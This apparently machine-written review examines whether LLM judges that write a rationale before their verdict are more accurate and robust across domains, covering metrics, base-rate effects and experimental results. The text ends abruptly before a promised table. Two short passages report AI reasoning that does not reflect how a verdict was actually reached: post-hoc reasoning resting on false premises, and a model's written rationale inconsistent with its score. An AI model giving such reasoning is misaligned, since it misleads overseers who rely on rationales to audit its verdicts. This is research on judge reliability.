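# Does Requiring a Written Rationale Before the Verdict Make LLM Judges More Robust Across Content Domains?

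## What a rationale before the verdict is, and how robustness across domains is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses text, usually text written by another language model. It may give a score, pick the better of two answers, or decide whether a statement is correct. A judge that does the last of these is usually called a verifier. Human assessment is slow and costly, so LLM judges are now used to rank model outputs, fill public leaderboards and train reward models, whose scores guide the training of other models (Yagubyan, *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026). They also inform decisions about which models to release (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, *Balanced Accuracy*, 2025). In peer review, the machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabricated citations (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, *HALLMARK*,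 2026).

An LLM judge can give its verdict immediately or write out its reasons (a rationale) first. Many people who write judge prompts ask for the rationale first, hoping that it will make verdicts more accurate and perhaps help them remain accurate when the domain (the kind of text or task being judged) changes, for example from encyclopedia articles to news or mathematics.

A football report from the reading-comprehension dataset DROP, which He, Zhang and Roth (2023), in *SOCREVAL*, reprint, makes a convenient example. The Oakland Raiders host the Houston Texans. Oakland takes the lead in the first quarter when JaMarcus Russell throws a 20-yard touchdown pass to Chaz Schilens. Houston's Vonta Leach replies with a 1-yard touchdown run, and more scores follow on both sides. The claim to check is that Schilens scored the first touchdown of the game. One judge, prompted in different ways,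 might produce any of these outputs:

| Format | What the judge writes |
|---|---|
| Verdict-only | Yes. |
| Rationale-first | The earliest touchdown in the passage is Russell's pass to Schilens. Leach's run comes after it. Yes. |
| Verdict-first | Yes. Schilens caught Russell's touchdown pass before Leach scored for Houston. |

A language model writes from left to right, so a written rationale can change the verdict only if it comes first. He and colleagues make the same point, and call the rationale-first order Explain-then-Predict and the verdict-first order Predict-then-Explain. Both formats use more tokens (the word-pieces that providers charge for) than a bare "Yes".

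A prompt that asks for a rationale before the verdict can differ only slightly from one that asks for the verdict alone. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example of each for grounded claim verification, which means deciding whether a given document supports a given claim. Both prompts supply the document and the claim and ask for a YES or a NO between two tags. The rationale-first version adds only an instruction to think about the problem and to put the reasoning between another pair of tags before the answer. In the paper's notation, a verdict-only verifier is a function M: C × D → {0, 1}, from claims and documents to labels, and a verifier that writes reasons is R: C × D → T × {0, 1}, where T is the set of possible reasoning texts. The notation doesn't specify the order of writing, so a verifier that gave its verdict before its reasons would have the same signature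 as R.

Some judges don't generate text. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which instead return a probability for each permitted answer. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that by November 2026 these models held the top five places on the leaderboard of LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of eleven datasets of documents and claims with human labels. So a verifier doesn't need to write to be competitive, but this doesn't show whether a given general-purpose model would do better with a rationale. Finding that out requires comparing the same model with and without one.

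### Prompted rationales, reasoning modes and trained verifiers

A judge model writes a prompted rationale in response to an ordinary instruction. Anyone can add this instruction to the prompt of any model that follows instructions, and the prompt's wording largely determines the rationale's length and content. For example, under the built-in prompt for rating an answer's coherence from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the judge writes an explanation between tags and then gives one of five permitted ratings.

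A model acquires its reasoning mode in training. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, has both a thinking and a non-thinking mode in the same model. The developers fine-tuned the largest models on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, and the smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when thinking is on, the model reasons inside a marked block before it responds. When thinking is off, the software inserts an empty block, and the model answers directly because it saw many empty blocks in training. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the model can also respond from incomplete thinking, which lets developers set a thinking budget.

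Developers have trained some verifiers specifically to write reasons. Rao and colleagues had a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, write step-by-step reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 claims. They kept the 24,100 cases in which its verdict matched the human label, and used them to fine-tune a one-billion-parameter model to produce the reasoning and then the answer. The fine-tuned model has seen thousands of worked examples of the task, so any gain over the original model combines the effect of writing reasons with the effect of training.

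These arrangements can also be combined, which makes their labels misleading. A judge with its reasoning mode on still writes out its reasoning before the verdict, even if the prompt asks only for a verdict. Asking this judge for a rationale as well tests the effect of adding a second text to the first. A null result would therefore be weak evidence about judges that would otherwise write nothing before the verdict.

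### Accuracy and auditability

The usual reason to ask an LLM judge for a rationale is to improve its accuracy. Anthropic advises developers to have a grading model think before it decides on a score, because this improves performance, especially on complex judgments. It also advises them to discard the reasoning afterward.

Reviewers who receive a rejected claim do want to read the rationale, because a bare "No" doesn't show which detail failed. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced LLM-AggreFact and a set of small specialised verifiers, lists as a limitation that its own models do not reveal how they reach a decision, which makes it hard to trace an error to a particular part of the claim.

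Auditability alone is not a reason to put the rationale first, since a judge that gives its verdict first also leaves an explanation. Auditability doesn't strictly require free text either. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the checker they describe, have several models answer closed questions about each part of a claim and store every answer, so a reviewer can trace how the verdict was reached. A written rationale is also not always a faithful record. In preliminary tests for *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning was often inconsistent with its score on one benchmark, and they replaced it with another model for that benchmark.

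### The measures

A verifier accepts or rejects each item in a set whose true labels are known. TP is the number of correct items it accepts, FN the number of correct items it rejects, FP the number of incorrect items it accepts, and TN the number of incorrect items it rejects.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of correct items the judge accepts |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of incorrect items the judge accepts |
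| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of accepted items that are correct |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | mean of the accuracy on correct items and on incorrect items |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | share of all items that are correct |

Recall is calculated only from correct items, and the false positive rate only from incorrect ones. Doubling the number of incorrect items therefore changes neither rate, provided the new items are about as hard as the old. Balanced accuracy combines the two rates, so it has the same property. A judge that guesses or accepts everything scores 50%. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges because it equals (J + 1)/2, where J, Youden's statistic, is recall minus the false positive rate. When a judge is used to compare two models' success rates, the measured difference is on average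 the true difference multiplied by J.

Precision is another matter, because accepted items come from both classes. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = b·r / [b·r + (1 − b)·f].

The same relation is easier to use as odds. The odds that an accepted item is correct equal the odds before judging, b/(1 − b), times r/f. Only r/f comes from the judge, since the odds before judging depend on the collection of items.

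Papers differ in which class they call "positive." Kim and colleagues call a fabricated citation a positive, so their false positive is a genuine reference that the checker flags as fake. Swapping the labels does not change balanced accuracy, but it changes what precision measures.

### What "robust" can mean

Researchers use the word for at least three properties, and a judge can have one without the others.

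Domain spread is the gap between a judge's scores in its best and worst domains on some measure. A small spread doesn't mean the judge is accurate, since one that decides by coin toss has a balanced accuracy of 50% in every domain and therefore a spread of zero. Worst-domain performance, the judge's score in its weakest domain, reveals this low accuracy and is often closer to what users worry about.

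The per-dataset scores that Hobbs and Hinson publish show that the spread between domains and the worst-domain score can both move differently from the average. Reader A, one of the commercial decision models inside their system, averages 77.9% balanced accuracy when used alone. Its scores range from 88.0% on REVEAL, which consists of reasoning steps checked against Wikipedia paragraphs, down to 60.7% on ExpertQA, which consists of answers to questions from experts in 32 fields. The full system averages 79.5%, with 90.6% on REVEAL and 60.0% on ExpertQA. The spread therefore grows from 27 to 31 points while the average improves. Few users would call that a loss of robustness, because most of the growth comes from a higher score on the best domain. The worst-domain score falls by only 0.7 points, and the leading published systems all score between 59.0% and 60.6% on ExpertQA, which suggests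 that something about the dataset limits them all.

Datasets also differ in more than subject matter. In LLM-AggreFact, source documents average about 100 words in REVEAL and nearly 1,700 in WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims with the web pages they cite. The datasets also used different labelling schemes, which *MiniCheck* merged, counting partly supported claims as unsupported. A gap between two datasets therefore reflects these differences as well as the effect of domain. Small samples also add to the gap. The set of CNN news summaries has only 57 unsupported claims, and the 95% interval for the full system's balanced accuracy on it runs from 69.8% to 83.0%. Because spread is the maximum minus the minimum, noise of that size tends to inflate it, and even a judge that was equally accurate in every domain would show some spread.

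The remaining sense of robustness is stability, which means that a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same item again or when someone changes a feature that shouldn't matter. Yagubyan measures stability under repetition with a flip rate. A judge compares the same two answers N times, and the flip rate is 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie)/N, the share of trials that differ from the most common outcome. Two small OpenAI models had a mean flip rate of 13.6% over 29 tasks with 50 trials each, and the rate reached 56% on one question. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so this is a stress test. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some flips may reflect position rather than chance.

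Dev and colleagues, at the RAND Corporation, test four judges on irrelevant changes, namely extra blank lines or indentation, paraphrase, and longer or shorter versions with the same content. None of the judges was reliable throughout, and stability also depended on the task. Across the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's results varied the most of the four on student essays and the least on harmful-content classification, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse. Each benchmark had only about ten source items, so these results are rough indications.

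A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found judges whose scores were consistent but wrong, each erring in its own direction. It also traced between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated runs to the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. An operator can therefore get much of this kind of consistency by lowering the temperature. For the same reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) distinguishes agreement between repeated scores from agreement with humans.

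*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) offers a small piece of evidence on whether a rationale affects stability. Twelve models judged the same datasets five times at temperature zero, using a basic prompt, one with detailed criteria and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. Agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%, and it differed by less than 0.4 points between prompt types. At temperature zero, there was little instability for a rationale to reduce, and asking for one added little. Agreement between runs also doesn't measure whether the verdicts were right.

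### Why precision gaps can mislead

A judge's precision can differ between domains even when its behaviour doesn't, because precision also depends on the share of items that are correct. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct items and 10% of incorrect ones in every domain. If 500 of 1,000 encyclopedic claims are correct, it accepts 450 correct claims and 50 incorrect ones, so its precision is 90%. If only 100 of 1,000 academic claims are correct, it accepts 90 correct claims and 90 incorrect ones, so its precision is 50%. A reader could mistake this 40-point gap for an inability to handle academic text.

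Next, suppose that requiring a rationale makes the judge slightly stricter, again equally in both domains, so it accepts 85% of correct items and 5% of incorrect ones. Precision rises to about 94% and 65% in the two domains. The gap shrinks to 29 points, so the rationale appears to have made the judge more robust across domains. If the rationale had made the judge more lenient by the same amount, the gap would have widened.

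| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Precision, base rate 50% | Precision, base rate 10% | Precision spread | Balanced accuracy, both domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 90% |
| Rationale, stricter | 85% | 5% | 94% | 65% | 29 points | 90% |
| Rationale, more lenient | 95% | 15% | 86% | 41% | 45 points | 90% |

Balanced accuracy is 90% in every row and every domain. Only r/f changes, rising from 9 to 17 in the stricter case and falling to about 6 in the lenient one. Shifts of this size are common. When Kim and colleagues tried four wordings of a citation-checking prompt on four models, each model's false positive rate moved by 10 to 37 points, while the ranking of the models barely changed. Asking for reasons also changes the prompt's wording, so it could easily make a judge stricter or more lenient without improving its discernment.

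Raw acceptance rates have the same weakness. In the example, the verdict-only judge accepts 50% of the encyclopedic claims and 18% of the academic ones, against true shares of 50% and 10%. The stricter judge accepts 45% and 13%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical correction, which subtracts the false positive rate from the acceptance rate and divides the result by recall minus the false positive rate. For the academic claims, this is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 for the verdict-only judge and (0.13 − 0.05)/0.80 for the stricter one, and both equal the true share of 10%. Estimating recall and the false positive rate requires a sample with human labels, and a separate one for each domain if the rates differ between domains.

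Base rates in real benchmarks vary at least as much as in the example. *MiniCheck* reports that 10% of the claims in the CNN test set are unsupported, compared with 69% in WiCE and 77% in REVEAL. The base rate also depends on how annotators divide a text. *WiCE* (2023) found that about 56% of subclaims were fully supported but only 33% of whole claims, because a single unsupported part keeps the whole claim from being fully supported. A judge with the 90% and 10% rates above would have a precision of 92% on the subclaims and 82% on the whole claims, even though both come from the same articles.

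Reader A's results show how much base rates can distort comparisons of precision across domains. Its balanced accuracy is lower on CNN news than on WiCE (67% against 86%), but its precision, calculated from the rates and counts that Hobbs and Hinson give, is higher on CNN (about 93% against 70%). Nine in ten of the CNN claims are supported, so a judge that accepted every one of them would have 90% precision. Reader A accepts almost two thirds of the unsupported CNN claims, but there are too few of them to lower its precision much. Setting both base rates to 50% in the formula gives precisions of about 61% on CNN and 84% on WiCE.

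A gap in precision between domains therefore means little unless the base rates match or the paper reports them so that readers can adjust for them. The same is true of a claim that rationales have narrowed such a gap.

Precision still matters to anyone who acts on a judge's output, because at the actual base rate the judge with the higher balanced accuracy can be the wrong choice. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of fabricated citations. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 16% of genuine references, for a balanced accuracy of about 88%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 48% but wrongly flagged 5%, for about 71%. If 2% of citations were fabricated, about 16% of Gemini's flags would be right, against roughly 10% of Claude's. Which judge is preferable depends on how much harm a missed fabrication does and how many false accusations the reviewers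 have time to check. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing a judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect items separately, alongside its raw scores. With those two numbers for each domain, a reader can calculate the precision at any base rate.

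## Why writing first could change the verdict

At each step of writing, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far and selects one. A verdict-only judge's verdict therefore depends on the prompt alone, and a rationale-first judge's on the prompt plus the rationale. Because the rationale-first judge could have written many different rationales, its overall probability of giving verdict v on input x is an average over all of them:

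p(v | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(v | x, r)

Here p(r | x) is the probability that the judge writes rationale r, and p(v | x, r) is the probability that it gives verdict v after writing r. *TRACT* (2025), which presents a method for training judges that reason before they score, starts from the same decomposition.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a news article supports a claim, and one sentence in the article backs the claim while another seems to qualify it. Of the rationales the judge might write, 60% focus on the supporting sentence and lead to a "yes" with 95% probability. The other 40% focus on the qualifying sentence and lead to a "yes" with 5% probability. The overall probability of a "yes" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 59%.

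Yet a judge that writes a single rationale reports either 95% or 5%, depending on which kind of rationale it writes, rather than anything close to 59%. A yes-or-no verdict with a 59% chance of "yes" has a variance of 0.59 × 0.41, or about 0.24. After either kind of rationale, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The remaining 0.19 comes from differences between rationales, which a single rationale doesn't show.

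Averaging several rationales approaches the 59%, but slowly. With five rationales, the average can be 5%, 23%, 41%, 59%, 77% or 95%. It favors "yes" about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single rationale, but the judge has to write five times as much.

Repeated runs agree at a temperature of zero only because the judge takes the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), so the other possible rationales never appear. At higher temperatures, the results vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports an experiment that drew ten scores per response at a temperature of 0.7, in which at least one score in five differed from the most frequent one.

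The formula also doesn't imply that the same model would put the probability at 59% if it gave only a verdict. It might give 80% or 20%. A rationale can therefore move the average probability, which is what people who ask for one hope for, and it can separately replace a graded probability with a nearly certain one.

### How one rationale sharpens the probabilities

To see the sharpening, we need to read the judge's probabilities as well as its words, because a sampled "yes" looks the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates the probability of a "yes" verdict by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that count as "yes" at the position where the verdict is due, then dividing by the total for "yes" and "no" together.

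In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) interrupted an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge after each token of its reasoning and recorded the probability that it would label the input "unsafe". For one harmless message, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false positives also rose, but this is partly a selection effect, because a case counts as a false positive only if its probability ends above 50%.

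The overall distribution of scores is better evidence. When a fine-tuned version of the model reasoned first, most of its scores on safety datasets fell below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without reasoning, many more fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Reasoning generally improved accuracy in the study, but wrong verdicts received scores as extreme as correct ones, so a strict threshold could no longer separate them. At a 1% false positive rate, the fine-tuned model caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without. Averaging the scores from the two modes recovered much of the benefit of each.

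### Scoring answers and choosing between them

The fullest study of this effect in judges is by Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and three small open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, which was built for evaluation. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers, either directly or after writing a short explanation. The answer pairs came from RewardBench (2,985 pairs covering chat, safety, mathematics and code) and MT-Bench (1,132 pairs on which the human raters agreed unanimously). A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

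The judges used three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the higher score wins. In pairwise scoring, it gets both answers together and rates each. In pairwise ranking, it gets both and picks the better one. Wang and colleagues ran the two pairwise formats in both orders, because judges often favour an answer because of its position.

They then extracted the result in two ways. The mode is the single most likely score, which is what a user sees in greedily decoded text. The mean weights every possible score by its probability. If two answers have 5 as their most likely score, the mode gives a tie, but means of 3.84 and 3.31 show a preference. To get the mean for pairwise ranking, they combined the probabilities from both orders before picking a winner. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons, mostly because it broke ties.

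The table shows accuracy on RewardBench using the mean. In each cell, the first percentage is for rationale-first judging and the second for verdict-only.

| Judge | Pointwise scoring | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4 / 88.0 | 87.1 / 87.6 | 88.6 / 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 / 79.3 | 72.1 / 76.8 | 74.2 / 68.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8 / 72.1 | 68.1 / 71.0 | 63.9 / 59.1 |
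| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6 / 75.2 | 70.5 / 70.8 | 69.7 / 48.8 |

Verdict-only judging did better in 30 of 40 comparisons, which covered four judges, two scoring formats, and five categories from the two benchmarks. These comparisons share judges and test items, so they are far from 40 independent trials, and the differences for GPT-4o are often under a point.

The probabilities narrowed, as expected from the formula. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of 0.039 after a rationale and 0.103 without one. Wang and colleagues measured this spread for GPT-4o and Llama in all three formats on both benchmarks, and it was smaller after a rationale in every case.

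How much this matters depends on how the user reads the verdict, because most of the information lost by writing a rationale first is not visible in the printed score anyway. Dropping the rationale from pointwise scoring on RewardBench raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average when the verdict was the mean of the judge's score distribution, but by only 1.4 when it was the mode. GPT-4o's mode was slightly more accurate with a rationale (85.1% against 84.0%).

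The three smaller models showed the opposite result in pairwise ranking, where they did better with a rationale. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is hard for a weak judge, so the reasoning gained outweighs the information lost. Scoring both answers before comparing them seems to provide a similar intermediate step, which would explain why the smaller models did well without a rationale in that format. Without a rationale, Prometheus's ranking accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Something besides the lost reasoning therefore probably contributed, perhaps an unfamiliar answer format.

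The reversal even occurs within a single domain. On RewardBench's mathematics and code items, Llama scored 70.2% with a rationale and 81.9% without in pointwise scoring, but 78.3% with and 64.6% without in pairwise ranking. Subject matter alone therefore can't determine whether a rationale helps. Dropping the rationale also had inconsistent effects on the gap between a judge's best and worst RewardBench categories. In pointwise scoring, Llama's gap widened from 30.4 to 37.0 points, even though its scores rose in every category, while GPT-4o's gap shrank from 21.9 to 14.5 points.

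Rationales also made position bias more extreme. When GPT-4o ranked RewardBench pairs in both orders, the average discrepancy between the two verdicts was almost the same with a rationale (0.086) as without (0.087). But the mean squared discrepancy, which gives large discrepancies more weight, was 0.083 with a rationale and 0.037 without. With a rationale, the verdicts apparently differed less often, but by more when they did.

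All of these results come from one greedily decoded rationale per judgment and one prompt design per format. Wang and colleagues didn't try averaging over many rationales, which recovers the 59% in the example above. Their results are evidence against relying on a single rationale, but leave open whether reasoning would help a judge that averages several. The judges also date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. In contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became less consistent when researchers removed the rationale.

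### Content or length

A rationale could change the average for either of two reasons. It might record intermediate results, such as which touchdown came first, that the model can use to reach its verdict. Or the extra tokens might just give the model more computation before the verdict, in which case almost any text would work.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested these explanations on problem solving. They had 25 models solve the same problems many times, then paired solutions in which the same model followed the same plan but wrote at least 1.5 times as much in one as in the other. Models write more when an attempt is going badly, so longer solutions look harmful in unmatched data. An unmatched comparison of a judge's long and short rationales would have the same problem.

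When solutions followed the same plan, length made almost no difference to accuracy. On the competition problems of MATH-500, the longer solutions of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate than the shorter ones. A family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.9 points from length, and some models without reasoning training gained on easier problems. Wang and Reid had a model label the extra text without telling it which solutions were correct. Checking distinguished the longer solutions that won from those that lost, most clearly in the DeepSeek family, but restatement and elaboration never did.

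In a separate experiment, six models received written reasoning, including a concise version padded with fluent but irrelevant text. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Fuller reasoning of comparable length led to higher accuracy than the padded version for every model, by 2 to 25 points. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, wordier reasoning lowered accuracy for two of four model families.

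None of these models was acting as a judge, but if judging works the same way, a rationale that matches each part of a claim to a sentence in the document should help more than one that paraphrases the claim at length.

### When the verdict is already settled

Even a rationale full of sensible checks might not affect the verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers could read a model's final answer from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations in the direction associated with another answer, the model often changed its answer, and its written reasoning then sometimes rested on false premises or didn't support the conclusion. These experiments used question answering, but if a judge also computed its verdict before writing the rationale, the rationale would come first only in the output.

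A judge can also fail to use what it can recognise. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judges claims with evidence on both sides and allowed "conflicting" as a verdict. On 150 such claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, the judges still chose "supports" or "refutes" 21% to 48% of the time. When Xu asked in a fresh context whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges answered yes for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong this way. Writing down the right observation may therefore not be enough to produce the right verdict.

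### Rationales supplied to the judge

In two further studies, researchers directly varied the text before the verdict by giving the judge a rationale it had not written for its own verdict. These studies therefore provide evidence about p(v | x, r), how the judge responds to a given rationale, but very little about p(r | x), how often a judge would write such a rationale itself.

In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) used 400 questions that require combining facts from several passages. A DeepSeek model produced an answer and a rationale, and a second call to the same model decided whether the evidence supported the answer. Zhang and Wu kept the evidence and answer fixed while they removed the rationale, paraphrased it, swapped a key name or date in it for a wrong one, or altered it to imply a different answer.

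When the prompt included an instruction to check the rationale, corrupting the rationale changed 34% to 55% of the verifier's support verdicts, while paraphrasing it changed 1% to 4%. Many of the changes after corruption were probably legitimate, because the verifier may have been rejecting the bad rationale rather than the answer. When Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on the answer and the rationale on one dataset, the verifier still marked the answer as supported in 84% to 90% of corrupted cases but marked the rationale as faithful in only 11% or 12%.

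A prompt that asked only whether the evidence supported the answer gives a cleaner estimate. With that prompt, corruption changed 10% to 22% of verdicts, and paraphrase changed at most 2.5%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, changed only 2% to 8% of its verdicts even with the checking prompt. It may have worked out the support from the evidence and largely ignored the supplied text. In a smaller test on verifying scientific claims from SciFact, corruption changed 34% to 45% of the labels.

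The verifier also missed errors, accepting the output in 16 of the 42 cases where human auditors confirmed that the corruption was valid. In a separate audit of ten corrupted cases that the verifier had accepted, a human who didn't know its verdicts rejected or marked as unclear nine of them.

Sound rationales barely changed the share of answers that the verifier called supported. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three datasets, that share was 86.5% without a rationale and 85.5% with the original one. Yet 14% of the individual verdicts differed between the two conditions, compared with 3% when Zhang and Wu ran the same input twice. The rationale changed verdicts in both directions, and the changes almost cancelled out.

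Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how LLM judges respond when a wrong answer comes with fluent reasoning. The judges saw either an answer alone or the answer with the reasoning that had produced it, and gave a verdict immediately. The answers came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, which got only 23.2% of 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset right. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all items. Dividing these by the shares of correct and wrong answers gives the rates below, first for the answer alone and then with the reasoning.

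| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 67% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 73% → 76% |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 79% → 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 81% → 74% |

The reasoning led the weak judge to accept nearly everything, but it made Claude much stricter. Claude's raw agreement with the true labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong, but its balanced accuracy fell because it also began to reject many correct answers. Balanced accuracy improved only for DeepSeek-V3.1.

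Strong judges were also affected. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from 17% to 87%. Tu and colleagues suspect that the stronger model's reasoning was plausible even when it was wrong.

They also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the length of Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate dropped from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers hadn't changed. Placing the same sentences at the end lowered it only to 39.2%. As more sentences were inserted, making them false had no consistent additional effect. The judges were clearly responding in part to how smoothly the reasoning read.

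In these experiments, the test closest to a self-written rationale had a model answer a question and immediately judge its own answer. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers, almost the same as the 61.7% it accepted as a separate judge that could see the reasoning. But it had written that reasoning to find an answer, and a rationale written to check one might be more critical.

### Where writing first should help

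The same averaging formula gives a rough condition for when a rationale pays off. Let s be the share of a judge's rationales that are sound, a₊ its accuracy after a sound rationale, a₋ its accuracy after a flawed one, and a₀ its accuracy when it gives only a verdict. Writing first improves accuracy if

s · a₊ + (1 − s) · a₋ > a₀.

Suppose a₊ is 95% and a₋ is 30%. If the immediate verdict is right 60% of the time, writing a rationale first helps as long as at least 47% of rationales are sound. If the immediate verdict is right 90% of the time, at least 93% of rationales must be sound. In an audit of 100 uncorrupted rationales, Zhang and Wu found factual or evidential errors in 11. At that error rate, writing a rationale first would make the judge more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second.

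Writing the rationale first should therefore help when checking takes several steps that the model can carry out but can't complete in an immediate answer, such as following a chain of facts across passages or, for a weaker model, comparing two long answers. It is more likely to hurt when the model's immediate judgment is already good, or when the model lacks the knowledge to reason correctly and writes a fluent but wrong rationale. When a graded score matters, as in ranking answers of similar quality or setting a strict threshold, a single rationale can make the score worse even if the printed verdicts stay just as accurate.

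How writing first affects robustness across domains should depend on why the judge does badly in its worst domain. If it does worst on academic papers because the evidence lies in several places, writing first should raise its score there and probably narrow the spread of scores across domains. If it does worst on them because it doesn't understand the subject, its rationales will also be wrong more often there, and the spread could widen.

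## Experiments that change only what the judge may write

The simplest way to test a rationale's effect is to give one judge the same items twice and change only what it may write, through the prompt or a limit on output length. Wang and colleagues used this design to compare judgment distributions, and other researchers have used it to measure agreement with human ratings, consistency and accuracy.

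### Explaining before or after the score

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) rate 1,600 summaries of news articles from the SummEval dataset under four output instructions. The first allowed only a score. The second was an open question, such as how coherent the summary was on a scale of 1 to 5, with no set format for the reply. The third required a score followed by an explanation, and the fourth required an analysis followed by a score. For every item they sampled 20 outputs and averaged the scores. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's r) with human ratings, and its last column is the plain average of the other four.

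| Instruction | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Open question | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Score, then explain | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Analyse, then score | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Requiring an analysis first raised the average by about 0.18, but 0.15 of that gain also appeared when the explanation came after the score and so could not affect it. Dropping the words "score only" produced about half the gain, even though ChatGPT still mostly replied with a bare number. Most of the improvement therefore came from the wording of the prompt. Chiang and Lee suggest that when ChatGPT has to explain a rating, it tends to choose one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones, but they did not test this.

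They found neither order clearly better. They also rated 360 dialogue responses from another dataset, Topical-Chat, and explaining also did at least as well there as giving only a score. The Topical-Chat results can't show which order is better, because the analyse-first correlations are identical in two tables that should use different calculations, which looks like a copying error.

Automatic step-by-step instructions were less reliable. In this technique, from an earlier method called G-Eval, the model turns the rating criteria into a list of evaluation steps, which the researcher adds to the prompt for every item. With score-only output, the steps raised the correlation for three of the four SummEval attributes and lowered it for fluency. On Topical-Chat, they made little difference to three attributes and lowered the correlation for the fourth. This is not very surprising, since the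 steps often paraphrased the criteria and contained nothing about the particular summary.

Explaining the ratings made them more stable. When Chiang and Lee opened the prompt with an irrelevant persona, the score-only correlation for coherence (with the automatic steps) fell from 0.45 to 0.31 or 0.33, depending on the persona. When the judge wrote an analysis first, the correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.59 or 0.60.

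Averaging 20 outputs also comes close to averaging over many rationales, which Wang and colleagues did not try. This may partly explain why ChatGPT's scores improved with an analysis while those of most of Wang and colleagues' judges got worse. However, the ChatGPT result comes from one obsolete model on two tasks.

### Consistency with and without a rationale

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* covers 13 judges and introduces SAGE, a test that needs no human labels. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 30 verdicts per question. One measure, instability, is the share of pairs for which the judge's preference changes when the answers swap places. Another is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for the six answers to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The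 easy set uses answers from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so they are much closer in quality.

The standard prompt asks for a rationale and then a verdict. For the ablation, the researchers told the judges to output only the verdict. The table shows the instability of seven of the judges, first with the rationale and then without.

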